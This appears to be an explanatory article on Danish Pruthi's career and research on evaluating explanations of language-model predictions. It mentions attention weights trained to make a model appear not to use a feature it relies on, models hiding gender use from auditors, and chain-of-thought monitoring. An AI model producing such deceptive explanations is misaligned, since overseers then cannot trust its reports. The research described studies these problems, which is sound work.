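# Danish Pruthi: career and research, from Carnegie Mellon to the Indian Institute of Science

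## Who is Danish Pruthi, and what path led from Carnegie Mellon to IISc?

Danish Pruthi is a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate language models and, above all, the explanations people give for the models' predictions. He is an assistant professor at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore, where he leads a group in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. His IISc staff page lists his interests as language processing, deep learning, model interpretability, "inclusive evaluation" and the ethics of AI.

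The interest in explanations comes from the difficulty of knowing why a neural network gives a particular answer. A network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative does so through millions of multiplications, and nobody can tell from them why it chose one label over the other. Researchers have invented hundreds of techniques to explain such answers. In the abstract of the 2023 UC Irvine seminar talk *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi complains that the inventors often don't state what the explanations are for or how to judge them.

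### Education and posts

Pruthi earned a degree in computer science at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in Pilani (BITS Pilani), where he studied from 2011 to 2015. The earliest publication in *Danish Pruthi*, his page on the bibliography service dblp, describes a wearable device that tracks a person's physical exercises. As an undergraduate he also worked at Google in Hyderabad and at Microsoft Research in India, as he later recalled on the website of Zachary Lipton's lab at Carnegie Mellon.

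He then spent a year, from 2015 to 2016, as a project assistant in Partha Talukdar's Machine and Language Learning Lab at IISc. With Talukdar and Yogesh Dahiya, he studied what makes people on the discussion site Reddit respond to a question. That paper may be listed under "Danish, Dahiya and Talukdar". The likely reason is that Pruthi's legal name at that time was only Danish, according to the biography in the Stanford NLP Group's notice of another talk, *Evaluating Explanations* (2023).

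In 2016 Pruthi moved to Pittsburgh to study at Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute, where he earned a master's degree in 2018 and a PhD in 2021. On his website, he names Lipton and Graham Neubig as his advisers and describes his doctoral research as work on the interpretability of deep learning models. Neubig works on machine translation and text generation, and he and Pruthi, with others, built compare-mt, a tool for comparing the output of text-generating systems. Lipton came to interpretability from machine learning, and had written in 2016 about what researchers mean when they call a model interpretable and whether the term had a settled meaning.

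William Cohen and Michael Collins joined the advisers on the thesis committee, according to Pruthi's CV, which is also the source for the hosts named below. The thesis is titled *Towards Model Understanding: A Framework to Furnish and Evaluate Interpretations*. dblp dates it 2024, but Pruthi must have received the degree earlier, since Stanford introduced Pruthi in April 2023 as already holding it.

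Bhuwan Dhingra, a fellow student, co-wrote more of Pruthi's early papers than anyone except the advisers. He was at Carnegie Mellon from 2015 to 2020, under Cohen and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, and worked mainly on systems that answer questions from text and from stores of facts. He and Pruthi first published together in 2018, on training question-answering systems with few labelled examples. They later wrote papers on misspellings, attention and finding the evidence for a prediction. Dhingra listed Carnegie Mellon as his affiliation on the early papers and Google on a later one, having joined Google as a student researcher in 2019. He has also taught at Duke University since 2021.

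Pruthi spent the summer of 2019 at Facebook AI Research in New York with Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist who compares how people and machines learn. In 2020 he was a summer intern at Google Research in Pittsburgh, then a student researcher there in the autumn. Cohen, who was also on his committee, hosted him both times. Cohen and Collins, who is known for statistical methods for parsing sentences, are co-authors of the paper in which Pruthi proposed measuring an explanation by how well it helps a student imitate a teacher.

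After the doctorate, Pruthi worked as an applied scientist at Amazon Web Services in Santa Clara from 2022 to 2023, then returned to Bangalore. UC Irvine introduced Pruthi as an assistant professor at IISc on 17 April 2023, though the Stanford NLP Group still wrote "incoming" three days later. The post is in the Department of Computational and Data Sciences. IISc's *Pratiksha Trust Initiative on Brain, Computation and Data Science* (2024), an activity report for 2023, also lists Talukdar in that department.

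After the move, Pruthi broadened his research while continuing his earlier work on explanations. In that report, he describes a new effort to make language and image models represent more of the world's countries. Schmidt Sciences gave him a fellowship for this work in 2023 (Schmidt Sciences, *Danish Pruthi*). In February 2024, he discussed both lines of research at the University of Washington Information School's *RAISE Seminar*, first presenting a framework for measuring the value of explanations and then calling for broader evaluation of models.

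### Word vectors that people can read

Pruthi's first substantial project at Carnegie Mellon dealt with word vectors, the numbers on which language systems are built. Each word's vector is a list of a few hundred numbers, and words with similar uses get similar lists. The vectors work well, but readers can't tell what the numbers mean. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) found the positions where "mathematics" has its most extreme values in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, and looked for other words with extreme values in the same positions. For one position, those words were "robes, tito, aviation, backward, dioceses".

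Their remedy draws on how people describe things. A person asked about Pittsburgh mentions its bridges and erratic weather, not its lack of a Statue of Liberty. Because people describe a thing by a few properties it has, the team looked for vectors with mostly zero entries and no negative ones. They trained an autoencoder, a network that must reproduce its input after passing it through a middle layer, and used the middle layer's activity as the new vector. Each GloVe vector of 300 numbers became one of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1.

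Training minimised a sum of three penalties:

L = RL + λ₁·ASL + λ₂·PSL

RL is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the network's copy of it. ASL, the average sparsity loss, grows when a middle-layer unit's average activity over all words exceeds a target, which the team set at 0.15. A unit could still meet that target by being slightly active for every word, so PSL, the partial sparsity loss, adds up Z × (1 − Z) over the units, where Z is a unit's activity. That product is zero when Z is 0 or 1 and largest at one half, so penalizing it pushes each unit to be either on or off. Adding PSL made the GloVe vectors 22% sparser and those from word2vec, a second popular set, 67% sparser, with about the same reconstruction error.

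In the new vectors, the positions for "mathematics" brought up groups of words such as "mathematical, equations, theory, quantum". To check whether this example was typical, Subramanian and colleagues ran a large crowdsourced test in which people had to spot an intruder word planted among the top words of a position. People found the new vectors much more interpretable than the originals, and the vectors also did better on a range of standard language tasks. However, the settings that gave the most coherent groups of words also lost the most information about the original vectors, so the team had to cap that loss. Later papers have adopted the method, including *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020), which sets out the same three-part penalty.

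The intruder test measures whether a position in the vector makes sense to people, but not whether a classifier built on the vectors uses that position. Pruthi set out to examine the second question in later research.

### Misspelled words

The second project grew out of a practical problem: spammers misspell words to get past filters, expecting that people will still understand them. People can read a word with its inner letters jumbled as long as the first and last letters stay in place. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) therefore limited their hypothetical attacker to changing inner letters. The attacker could swap two adjacent letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a nearby letter on the keyboard, but could not alter short words or common function words.

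Within those rules, they tried every possible edit until one changed the classifier's answer. A single well-chosen edit cut the accuracy of BERT, then the leading language model for such tasks, from 90.3% to 45.8% on film reviews. Two edits per sentence could make a classifier no more accurate than guessing.

The usual defence, adversarial training, adds misspelled examples to the classifier's training data, but it helped little. The team instead put a word recogniser in front of the classifier to predict the intended word from the sentence around it. The recogniser's input for each word is the first letter, the last letter and an unordered bag of the letters between, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" are identical. Words outside its 10,000-word vocabulary go to a second recogniser trained on a larger collection of reviews. Together, the two recognisers got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with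 11.2% for the best free spell checker the team could find, and brought BERT's accuracy back up to 75%. For swapped letters alone, accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 69.2% for adversarial training.

More surprisingly, a better recogniser did not always make the classifier safer. Pruthi and colleagues traced this to what they called sensitivity, the share of a sentence's misspelled versions that still reach the classifier as different inputs. If a hundred misspellings collapse into ten distinct inputs, sensitivity is 0.1 and the attacker has ten things to try. Sensitivity also explains why classifiers that read letter by letter were more fragile than those that read whole words. A whole-word classifier treats nearly every misspelling as the same "unknown word", but a letter-by-letter one receives a new input each time, which gives the attacker more chances.

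The result is limited because the recogniser was trained on the same four kinds of edit that the attacker then used, while a real spammer can also change first letters or write digits for letters. The problem has persisted since the paper, and *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, covers several competing forms of adversarial training. Pruthi returned to the fragility of classifiers in 2023. An abstract on the ACL Anthology's page *Danish Pruthi* attributes much of this fragility to a mismatch between the task a model first learns and the task it is later adapted to, and to the untrained layers that engineers add in between.

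### Attribution, attention and faithfulness

Running such an attack also shows something about which words a prediction depends on, since damaging one of them changes the answer. Much of the research on explanation aims to find the same information. An attribution is an explanation that marks the parts of the input said to have driven the prediction. If a classifier labels the sentence "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" positive, an attribution might highlight the word "superb".

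Attention is an easy source of attributions. Many networks represent each word as a vector and then combine the vectors into one, giving each word a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For example, "superb" might get 0.70, "thin" 0.15 and the other seven words the remaining 0.15. A heat map of these weights may not show the reason for the answer, because the network's earlier layers have usually mixed information between neighbouring words before it applies the weights. The vector for "superb" may carry a good deal of information about "acting", so a low weight on a word is poor evidence that the word did not matter.

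Suppose that reviewers in the training data who mentioned the acting nearly always liked the film, and that the classifier learned this shortcut. It would still call the sentence positive if "dreadful" replaced "superb". Highlighting "superb" is then a plausible explanation, meaning that it looks right to a person whether or not it reflects what the model did. A faithful explanation reflects what produced the prediction, so it would highlight "acting", though most readers would think it the worse explanation.

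The two properties can coincide, and in a well-behaved classifier they often will, but a person looking at the highlighted sentence can judge only the first. Peter Hase, who has also worked on evaluating explanations, concluded in a thesis defence that users "can't tell when explanations are good or not". Asking people whether they like an explanation will therefore reward the plausible one, even when it hides a fault.

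Faithfulness is harder to measure because there is seldom an independent record of the model's true reasons to check an explanation against. The shortcut in the invented example was known in advance, but people usually want an explanation of a real classifier in order to find out whether it uses a shortcut.

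## How did Pruthi and colleagues at Google propose to measure an explanation?

Different attribution methods mark different words in the same review. Agreement between them would have been some evidence of what the classifier relied on, even without a record of its true reasons. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2022) applied seven popular methods to one classifier of film reviews and compared the 10% of words that each method scored highest. Of the 21 pairs of methods, 19 had less than 30% of those words in common. LIME and DeepLIFT shared 11%, compared with the 10% expected for words drawn at random.

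Many inventors of explanation methods had checked them only by looking at a few examples, which favours methods whose explanations look plausible. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) had also found that a model's attention weights can make it appear not to use a feature that it still relies on.

*Evaluating Explanations* proposed measuring whether an explanation helps someone learn to predict the model's outputs. Pruthi did part of the work during stays at Google, where four of the seven co-authors worked. A first version appeared in December 2020, and the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published the final version in 2022.

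### The teacher and its students

The paper illustrates the idea with graduate admissions. An applicant who wants to know how a committee decides can study past applications and their outcomes, then try to predict the outcomes of new ones. If the committee also gives a reason for each past decision, and the reasons are informative, the applicant's predictions should improve. The size of the improvement measures how informative the reasons are. Saying that the committee received too many applications, for example, would not improve the predictions.

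In the general version, the committee is the teacher, the model that needs explaining, and the applicant is the student. The teacher first labels a set of examples. One student trains on these examples and labels. A second student of the same design also gets an explanation of each label during training. Both then predict the teacher's labels on new examples, without explanations. The true labels aren't used, so if the teacher labels a glowing review negative, a good student does too.

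The score is the simulation accuracy:

A(f_S, f_T) = E_x[ 1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)} ]

Here f_T(x) is the teacher's answer to example x and f_S(x) is the student's. The bracketed term is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they differ, and E_x averages it over the test examples. The value of a set of explanations is the second student's simulation accuracy minus the first student's.

The student sees no explanations during the test because they could give away the teacher's answers. For example, an explanation could highlight the opening words of a review whenever the teacher's answer is positive, and the next few words whenever it is negative. The highlighting gives no reason for the answer, yet a student who saw it during the test could score 100% by checking where it falls. Genuine explanations can give away the answer in the same way, and the student's score would then not distinguish them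 from fake ones. When the test includes no explanations, even a student who has learned the code perfectly cannot use it.

A second loophole, which Pruthi and colleagues call an apparent "bug", is that an explanation listing every weight in the teacher's network would let the student copy the teacher outright. They therefore allow only formats that people can read, such as highlighted words, and they include students whose networks are built differently from the teacher's, so that copied weights would be useless.

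### Learning from highlighted words

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues tried two ways of using the highlighting to train a network, which cannot simply read an explanation as a human student can.

Attention regularization acts on the student's own attention weights. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · KL(α_exp ‖ α_student)

The distribution α_exp spreads its weight evenly over the highlighted words and leaves almost none for the rest, while α_student is the student's attention. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore pushes the student to attend to the highlighted words.

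Multitask learning gives the student two jobs, predicting the teacher's label and marking the words that the explanation marked:

L = −Σᵢ [ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) + log p(eᵢ | xᵢ; φ, θ) ]

The i-th example has a label yᵢ and a set of marked words eᵢ. Predicting the label and finding the marked words both use the parameters θ, but only the second task uses φ. Training the model to find the marked words can therefore improve the layers it uses to predict the label. If the marked words are unrelated to the label, this extra training should not help.

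Before comparing attribution methods, the team checked that students could learn from explanations known to be reasonable. They used film reviews in which people had marked the passages that would persuade a reader to see or avoid the film. With 600 reviews, attention regularization raised a student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, while multitask learning did not help until the student had 900. The team then erased the human marks at random, and accuracy fell as more marks were erased (a correlation of −0.72). The score therefore tracked the quality of explanations in this controlled test, though the team acknowledged that erasing marks is a crude way to make an explanation worse.

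### How the seven methods fared

In the main experiment, the teacher was BERT-base, trained on IMDb film reviews, and it classified 93.5% of test reviews correctly. The four kinds of student were BERT-base, the larger BERT-large, and two BiLSTMs, one with an attention layer and one without. A BiLSTM is an older type of network that reads text word by word in both directions. Every explanation method highlighted exactly 10% of the words, so none could score better just by highlighting more.

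A BERT-base student trained on 2,000 examples with labels alone agreed with the teacher on 92.6% of new reviews. When it was also given attention explanations, using attention regularization, it agreed on 95.2%. This cut disagreements by about a third, from 74 to 48 per 1,000 reviews. Without explanations, a BERT-base student trained on 8,000 examples, four times as many, reached only 94.9%.

The table shows results for two of the students, each trained on 2,000 examples with attention regularization. The last column averages the paper's ranks over all seven combinations of student and training method. The rankings include the three controls, so they run from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

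| Explanation | How it chooses words | BERT-base student | BiLSTM student with attention | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | The teacher's attention weights | 95.2% | 84.6% | 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up the answer's sensitivity to the word at 50 points between a reference input and the real one | 93.6% | 85.5% | 2.5 |
| Layer conductance | Follows the word's influence through the teacher's first layer | 93.5% | 85.5% | 3.2 |
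| DeepLIFT | Compares the teacher's response with its response to an all-zero input | 93.4% | 83.5% | 5.3 |
| LIME | Alters the text many times and fits a simple linear model to the teacher's answers | 92.6% | 83.7% | 5.7 |
| Gradient norm | Size of the answer's sensitivity to a tiny change in the word | 92.4% | 83.9% | 5.9 |
| Gradient × input | The same sensitivity, multiplied by the word's vector | 92.2% | 83.8% | 6.3 |
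| Random words (control) | Chance | 92.4% | 82.2% | 7.4 |
| No explanation (control) | None | 92.6% | 82.1% | 8.1 |
| Trivial code (control) | First 10% of words if positive, next 10% if negative | 88.3% | 72.4% | 9.2 |

Attention ranked first with both BERT students, whether they learned through attention regularization or multitask learning. Its lead does not seem to come only from attention regularization, which teaches the student to imitate attention, because it also ranked first under multitask learning and near the top with the BiLSTM that has no attention layer to regularize. It stayed first for the BERT-base student when the team varied the share of highlighted words from 5% to 40%.

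The trivial code, which would earn a perfect score in a test that shows students the explanations, hurt the students' accuracy here. Attention regularization forced them to focus on the start of the review, which often doesn't contain the verdict. The exception was the plain BiLSTM, which, with 4,000 examples, scored 71.1% unaided, 75.8% with random words, 77.4% with the trivial code and 78.1% with attention. The paper does not mark the gains from random words and the trivial code as statistically significant, but they make it hard to attribute the BiLSTM's seven-point gain from attention to the content of the explanations. Almost any second task may have steadied its training.

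The top three places in the ranking of methods are fairly secure, but the order below them depends on the kind of student. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The average across all pairs of student and training method was 0.52, which means that, leaving ties aside, two rankings put about three in four pairs of methods in the same order. Changing settings such as the size or learning rate of one BiLSTM hardly affected the ranking (tau was 0.95), but changing the kind of student did. For example, DeepLIFT came close to second for BERT-large and close to last for BERT-base under multitask learning.

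Pruthi and colleagues list this dependence among the limits of their work and advise averaging over varied students and, where possible, checking with the people who will use the explanations. They compared only explanations of one format. Anyone comparing a written sentence with a highlighted phrase would first have to make sure that both carry a similar amount of information. It is also hard to check the ranking against human opinion, because people can judge only how plausible an explanation is. The paper's small test on people found no significant difference between explanations.

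The team also tried a question-answering teacher, whose explanations link a phrase in the question to the phrase in the passage that refers to the same thing. These explanations helped the student less as it trained on more examples. They raised its F1 score, which measures the overlap between its answers and the teacher's, by 7.9 points with 250 examples and by 2.9 with 4,000, but made no difference with 16,000.

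### Why first place does not make attention safe

Pruthi found attention untrustworthy in one paper and the best of seven methods in the next because the two papers addressed different questions. The teacher in the student test was an ordinary classifier that nobody had trained to hide anything. An auditor can't assume the same about a model whose company has a reason to hide that it uses gender.

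Even with an honest developer, averaging over many examples is the wrong way to find a rare fault. Suppose a hiring model's decisions are based on qualifications, except in 2% of cases, where gender changes the outcome. An explanation that marks only qualifications could help a student match 98% of the decisions. It would score very well, but the auditor would learn nothing about the 2% of cases that prompted the audit.

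Another difficulty is that the teacher was right 93.5% of the time, so anything that makes a student better at judging reviews will usually make it agree with the teacher more often. Words such as "superb" help a student learn sentiment whether or not this teacher used them. A high score therefore shows that an explanation helps a student learn to predict the teacher, but not that the explanation is faithful.

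### Training explanations to teach

*Evaluating Explanations* ends by suggesting that the score be used as a training goal, starting with the teacher's attention heads. A head is one of many sets of attention weights that a large network computes side by side. People who want a single heat map usually average the heads or pick one by hand. In *Learning to Scaffold* (2022), Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, including Pruthi and Neubig, instead gave each head a coefficient and set the coefficients according to the students' progress.

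This takes two nested optimizations. Leaving out some detail about how the student produces explanations of its own, they are:

θ*(φ) = argmin_θ E_train[ L_sim(S_θ, T) + β · L_expl(S_θ, E_φ) ]

φ* = argmin_φ E_new[ L_sim(S_θ*(φ), T) ]

In the first line, a student S with parameters θ learns to match the teacher's answers (L_sim) and explanations (L_expl, with weight β). The second line adjusts the explainer's parameters φ so that the resulting student does better on new examples given without explanations. Training a new student after every change to φ would take far too much computation, so the method alternates between single updates to θ and φ. The teacher stays fixed because the aim is to explain it as it is.

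On film reviews, with 500 examples, the median student agreed with the teacher 81.7% of the time without explanations, 84.8% with the best fixed method and 91.5% with learned explanations. With 2,000 examples, learned explanations reached 92.8%, but averaging the heads of the teacher's last layer already gave 91.5%. The advantage was smaller for images. With 9,000 images, learned explanations and a plain average over all heads both gave about 86%. On a third task, predicting the quality of machine translations, learned explanations were clearly better than the other methods at one training size, but a simple gradient method did slightly better at the largest.

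The method also depends on the function that turns the coefficients into weights. Fernandes and colleagues used sparsemax, which sets most of the weights to zero. When they used the more common softmax, which gives every head some influence, students on the translation task did worse than students with no explanations (a correlation with the teacher of 0.74 against 0.77).

The learned explanations looked more like human ones, although they weren't trained to. On reviews with human markings, they scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.68 for averaged attention and 0.75 for the best single attention head, which can be found only by using the human markings. Three volunteers also preferred the learned explanations on images. These tests measure plausibility, and the authors warn against judging explanations by simulation alone.

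Among the fixed methods they tested, averaged attention again helped students, but integrated gradients, second in *Evaluating Explanations*, made students slightly worse than unaided ones with 1,000 and 2,000 film reviews. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, likewise found attention among the three most helpful methods and integrated gradients less helpful. Both studies feed explanations to the student through its attention, which may give attention-based explanations an advantage. In the translation study, students also received the attributions during the test, and some of these were computed from the correct translation, so they could have leaked the answer.

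In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) pursued a similar aim with language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They rewarded reasoning that let a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's answer to an altered question. When the alteration removed a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, a monitor's score for detecting the hint's influence rose by 35 points. On more general alterations, the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points.

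### Explanations from language models

Pruthi and colleagues designed the teacher-student test for classifiers and highlighted words, and left written explanations to future work. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used the test on three language models that answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They compared explanations the models wrote themselves with simple statements built from highlighted sentences or words ("The model mainly relies on...").

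Their main experiment differs from Pruthi's. A judge, GPT-5-mini, is given a model's answer to one question and predicts the model's answer to another question about the same passage, first without an explanation and then with one. Naming the most influential sentence raised the judge's rate of exact predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18 to 24 points, and explanations written after the answer raised it by 3 to 4.

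Hong and Roth then trained small students using Pruthi's method and tested them on new questions without the teacher's explanations. The benefit of highlighted sentences disappeared. For Llama, one of the three models, the change was +16.9 points with the judge and −1.0 with the student. The likely cause is that the judge's instructions did not include the passage. An explanation that quoted a sentence from it therefore gave the judge text that might contain the next answer, and even a randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points. The student always had the passage, so a quoted sentence added no information.

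Step-by-step reasoning still helped, by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. It is less clear that students learned how these particular models reach their answers, because one model's reasoning also helped the judge predict the other models' answers. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's answers and about 18 when it predicted those of each of the other two models. Much of what the judge learned from the reasoning was therefore how to answer the questions. In the film-review experiment, too, learning the task is hard to separate from learning to predict the teacher.

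This confusion gets worse when the student is a language model that already knows the task. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave such students only a description of the task and the names of the classes. On several datasets, the students still predicted more than 70% of the teacher's answers, although the teacher was wrong on half of the test examples. To make the students depend on the explanations, the researchers replaced class names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0". The best explanation was then just the name of the predicted class, which revealed what "Class_0" stood for. Withholding explanations during the test did not prevent this kind of leak, because the students had already seen the name while learning.

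## Do explanations help people, and can the scores for them be trusted?

Pruthi designed the teacher-student test so that the student could be either a person or a model. Models are easier to use as students because they can be trained on thousands of examples and have no prior opinions about films. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues also ran a small version of the test with 30 crowdworkers to see whether explanations help people too. Pruthi has also co-written two larger studies that used human participants.

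### Guessing a classifier's answers

Each of the 30 workers saw the teacher's answers to 40 film reviews, with some words highlighted, then guessed its answers to 20 more reviews without highlights. One group's highlights came from LIME, another's from attention, and the control group's were random. The teacher was usually right, so a worker could have done well just by judging whether each review was favourable. To prevent this, the team picked reviews so that the teacher was wrong about half of them.

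The workers guessed correctly 68% of the time with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant (p-values from 0.14 to 0.87). With about ten people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large benefit. The gap between attention and random highlights is little more than one review per person, so the results don't show that attention is useless or that random highlights are better. The study also can't show whether highlights are better than no highlights, because every group had them.

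Pruthi and colleagues suspected that people can't learn how a model behaves from a few fixed examples. They suggested letting people try their own inputs.

### Editing fake hotel reviews

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, which appeared at AAAI 2022. Their classifiers sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. People get only about 60% of these reviews right, while a simple linear model got 87.8% and BERT 89.8%, so the classifiers must rely on cues that most people miss. Because people have few firm ideas about what a fake review looks like, they are also less likely to mistake their own judgement for the model's.

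The 173 participants each worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. For each review, they first guessed whether the model would call it genuine or fake. They then had three minutes to edit the review to make the model change its answer or become less confident in it. After each edit they saw the model's new answer and confidence, and during training they also saw new highlights. The edited review had to describe the same experience of the hotel, so they could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not make up a complaint about rude staff. On average they made 7.5 edits per review, so each person saw the model respond to about 225 different texts.

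Participants saw no highlights on the test reviews, but they could still edit the reviews and watch the model's confidence. One test review followed every two training reviews, because people in an earlier study had found it hard to remember what they learned until a separate test at the end.

Arora and colleagues measured how often participants guessed the model's answer, how often their edits reversed that answer, and how far the edits lowered the model's confidence. None of the explanations made a clear difference to how often participants guessed correctly. Accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 60.5% across all groups, even though participants could experiment freely. Explanations did not help people guess the linear model's answers either, although researchers often call linear models inherently interpretable.

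Editing showed clearer differences between the explanations. The table shows how many percentage points more each group lowered the model's confidence than a control group without explanations, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Explanation during training | Training reviews | Test reviews, no highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The model's own word weights | 13.8 [7.6, 19.9] | 2.9 [−0.2, 6.0] |
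| BERT | LIME | −0.3 [−6.4, 5.7] | −2.9 [−8.6, 2.8] |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 6.7 [0.7, 12.6] | 1.0 [−4.6, 6.6] |
| BERT | Word weights from a linear imitator | 11.7 [5.7, 17.7] | 5.0 [−0.7, 10.7] |
| BERT | The imitator's word weights and a list of cue words | 19.1 [13.3, 25.0] | 14.3 [8.7, 19.9] |

For the linear model, word weights helped a lot while participants could see them, but much less afterwards. Arora and colleagues call the remaining gain significant at the 5% level, but their table gives an interval that includes zero and marks the gain as significant only at the 10% level.

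When the model was BERT, LIME and integrated gradients, which explain one review at a time, had no measurable benefit once the highlights were removed. Explanations of a linear model trained to imitate BERT did help. The team trained it on about 13,700 TripAdvisor hotel reviews labelled by BERT, and its answers matched BERT's 88.2% of the time. One group saw highlights based on the linear model's word weights, along with the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 that counted most towards "fake". In the test, this group's edits reversed BERT's answer for 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% in the control group. The evidence for the highlights without the word list is weaker, as the table shows.

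A likely reason is that a linear model gives a word the same weight wherever it appears, so someone who learns that a word counts towards "fake" can use that in the next review. A LIME highlight describes the model's behaviour around a single review, so the participant has to work out the general pattern from 20 such cases. In the LIME group, the first word participants replaced came from the most strongly highlighted fifth of the review 67% of the time, so inattention doesn't explain LIME's failure.

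The cue words did affect BERT's output, since participants tested their edits on BERT itself and not on its imitator. Still, the test partly measured memory for a list of 40 words, and 18% of the insertions people made in the test contained one of them. The same group was no better than the control group at guessing BERT's answers (55.7% against 57.1%). They had learned some words that would push BERT's predictions one way or the other, but not how it reached a prediction from a whole review.

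### When highlights make people less accurate

People often use a model's output to make a decision of their own, and an explanation that helps them predict the model may not help with that decision. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023), Kim, Chen and colleagues, including Pruthi, studied a task that resembles assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Participants read a summary and had three minutes to decide which of three news articles it came from. A model scored each article's similarity to the summary. There were four easy questions and 12 hard ones. In the hard ones, all three articles covered the same topic, and the highest-scoring article was correct only a third of the time.

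The team divided 271 participants into five groups. The control group saw only the scores. A second group also saw highlights from SHAP, a widely used attribution method that divides the credit for a model's output among the words. A third saw key sentences picked by BERTSum, a summarization program. The last two groups saw highlights from methods the team built for the task, which marked the article sentences that best matched each summary sentence. One method, called Semantic, matched sentences by meaning, and the other by shared wording.

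On the hard questions, the control group chose the right article 46.6% of the time. SHAP reduced this to 35.2% and BERTSum to 36.7%, while Semantic raised it to 58.6%. The shared-wording method also helped, and all four differences from the control group were significant. People using Semantic also took 33 seconds per hard question instead of 42.

SHAP shows what raised or lowered the model's score. That score was usually misleading on these questions, so even a perfectly faithful explanation could have drawn people towards the wrong article. The SHAP group's accuracy was close to the model's own 33.3%, which fits this account but does not prove it. Clutter may also have contributed, as the SHAP group complained most about too many highlights. The custom methods' success calls for some caution, because the team that developed them also designed the task. The team had edited some summaries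 to include details that appeared in only one of the articles, and sentence matching is well suited to finding such details.

Most participants in every group shown highlights called them helpful, even in the groups that did worse because of them, so a developer relying only on these opinions would have kept SHAP.

### Confidence without accuracy

The same gap appears with explanations that language models write. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a related question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the related one. Participants made each prediction first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. An explanation that makes people much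 more certain but hardly more accurate may do harm by discouraging them from checking.

In October 2026, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues returned to fake reviews in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, this time with product reviews from online shops. They interviewed ten people about how they spot fakes, then told ChatGPT to classify reviews and explain its decisions using the same kinds of cue, such as contradictions or generic praise. Another 166 people compared these written explanations with highlighted words from an older classifier. They preferred the written ones on all six qualities in the questionnaire, including trust and ease of understanding. The average ratings ranged from 0.83 to 1.33 on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour the written explanations.

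The preference is clear, but Naveed and colleagues measured only perceptions, not whether the explanations were faithful or helped people make better decisions. They designed the explanations to match how people already reason, which is close to the definition of a plausible explanation. ChatGPT classified every review in the study correctly, so no participant saw a persuasive justification of a wrong classification. Five of the six ratings were so closely correlated (0.87 or higher) that they probably reflect one overall impression.

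### Scoring explanations by deleting words

Many researchers avoid these problems by scoring explanations automatically. Two popular scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, come from a benchmark called ERASER. Both compare a classifier's confidence in its answer before and after part of the text is gone:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(e) − f(x)

Here x is the full text, e is the highlighted words, and f is the classifier's confidence in the answer it gave for the full text. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give the example "I like this movie. The acting is great." The classifier is 70% confident that this is positive. If its confidence falls to 40% without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.3. If its confidence is 65% with only the highlighted words, sufficiency is −0.05. Higher is better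 for both scores as written here, although the original benchmark defines sufficiency with the opposite sign.

Deleting the words a model relies on should change its answer, but a review with words missing is unlike anything the classifier saw in training, so its confidence may drop because the text is strange. These scores can also favour particular methods. When Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues applied them to their seven attribution methods, LIME came first on both scores but only fifth in the teacher-student test. They attributed this to LIME learning from altered sentences much like the ones used for scoring. The rankings from these scores and from the teacher-student test agreed only moderately, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.39.

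Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Hsia and colleagues showed that it applies to scores for explanations. On film reviews, they raised comprehensiveness by an average of 0.59 without changing the classifier's accuracy on full reviews or the words highlighted in them, so the explanations were no better than before. After the manipulation, even random highlights scored 0.65, whereas the best real method had scored 0.38 before it. Sufficiency rose by only 0.05 on film reviews, where it had little room to improve, but by 0.20 on a set of yes/no questions. EVAL-X is a set of metrics designed to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, but the team obtained high scores on it with such explanations.

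Hsia and colleagues argue that a good benchmark must be hard to improve on without making real progress, because people are supposed to optimize it. For example, lowering the error rate on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, required better computer vision. This is their reply to the objection that someone determined enough can game any score. They don't rule out a sound measure of explanations, and point out that researchers proposed and rejected several definitions of privacy before settling on a rigorous one.

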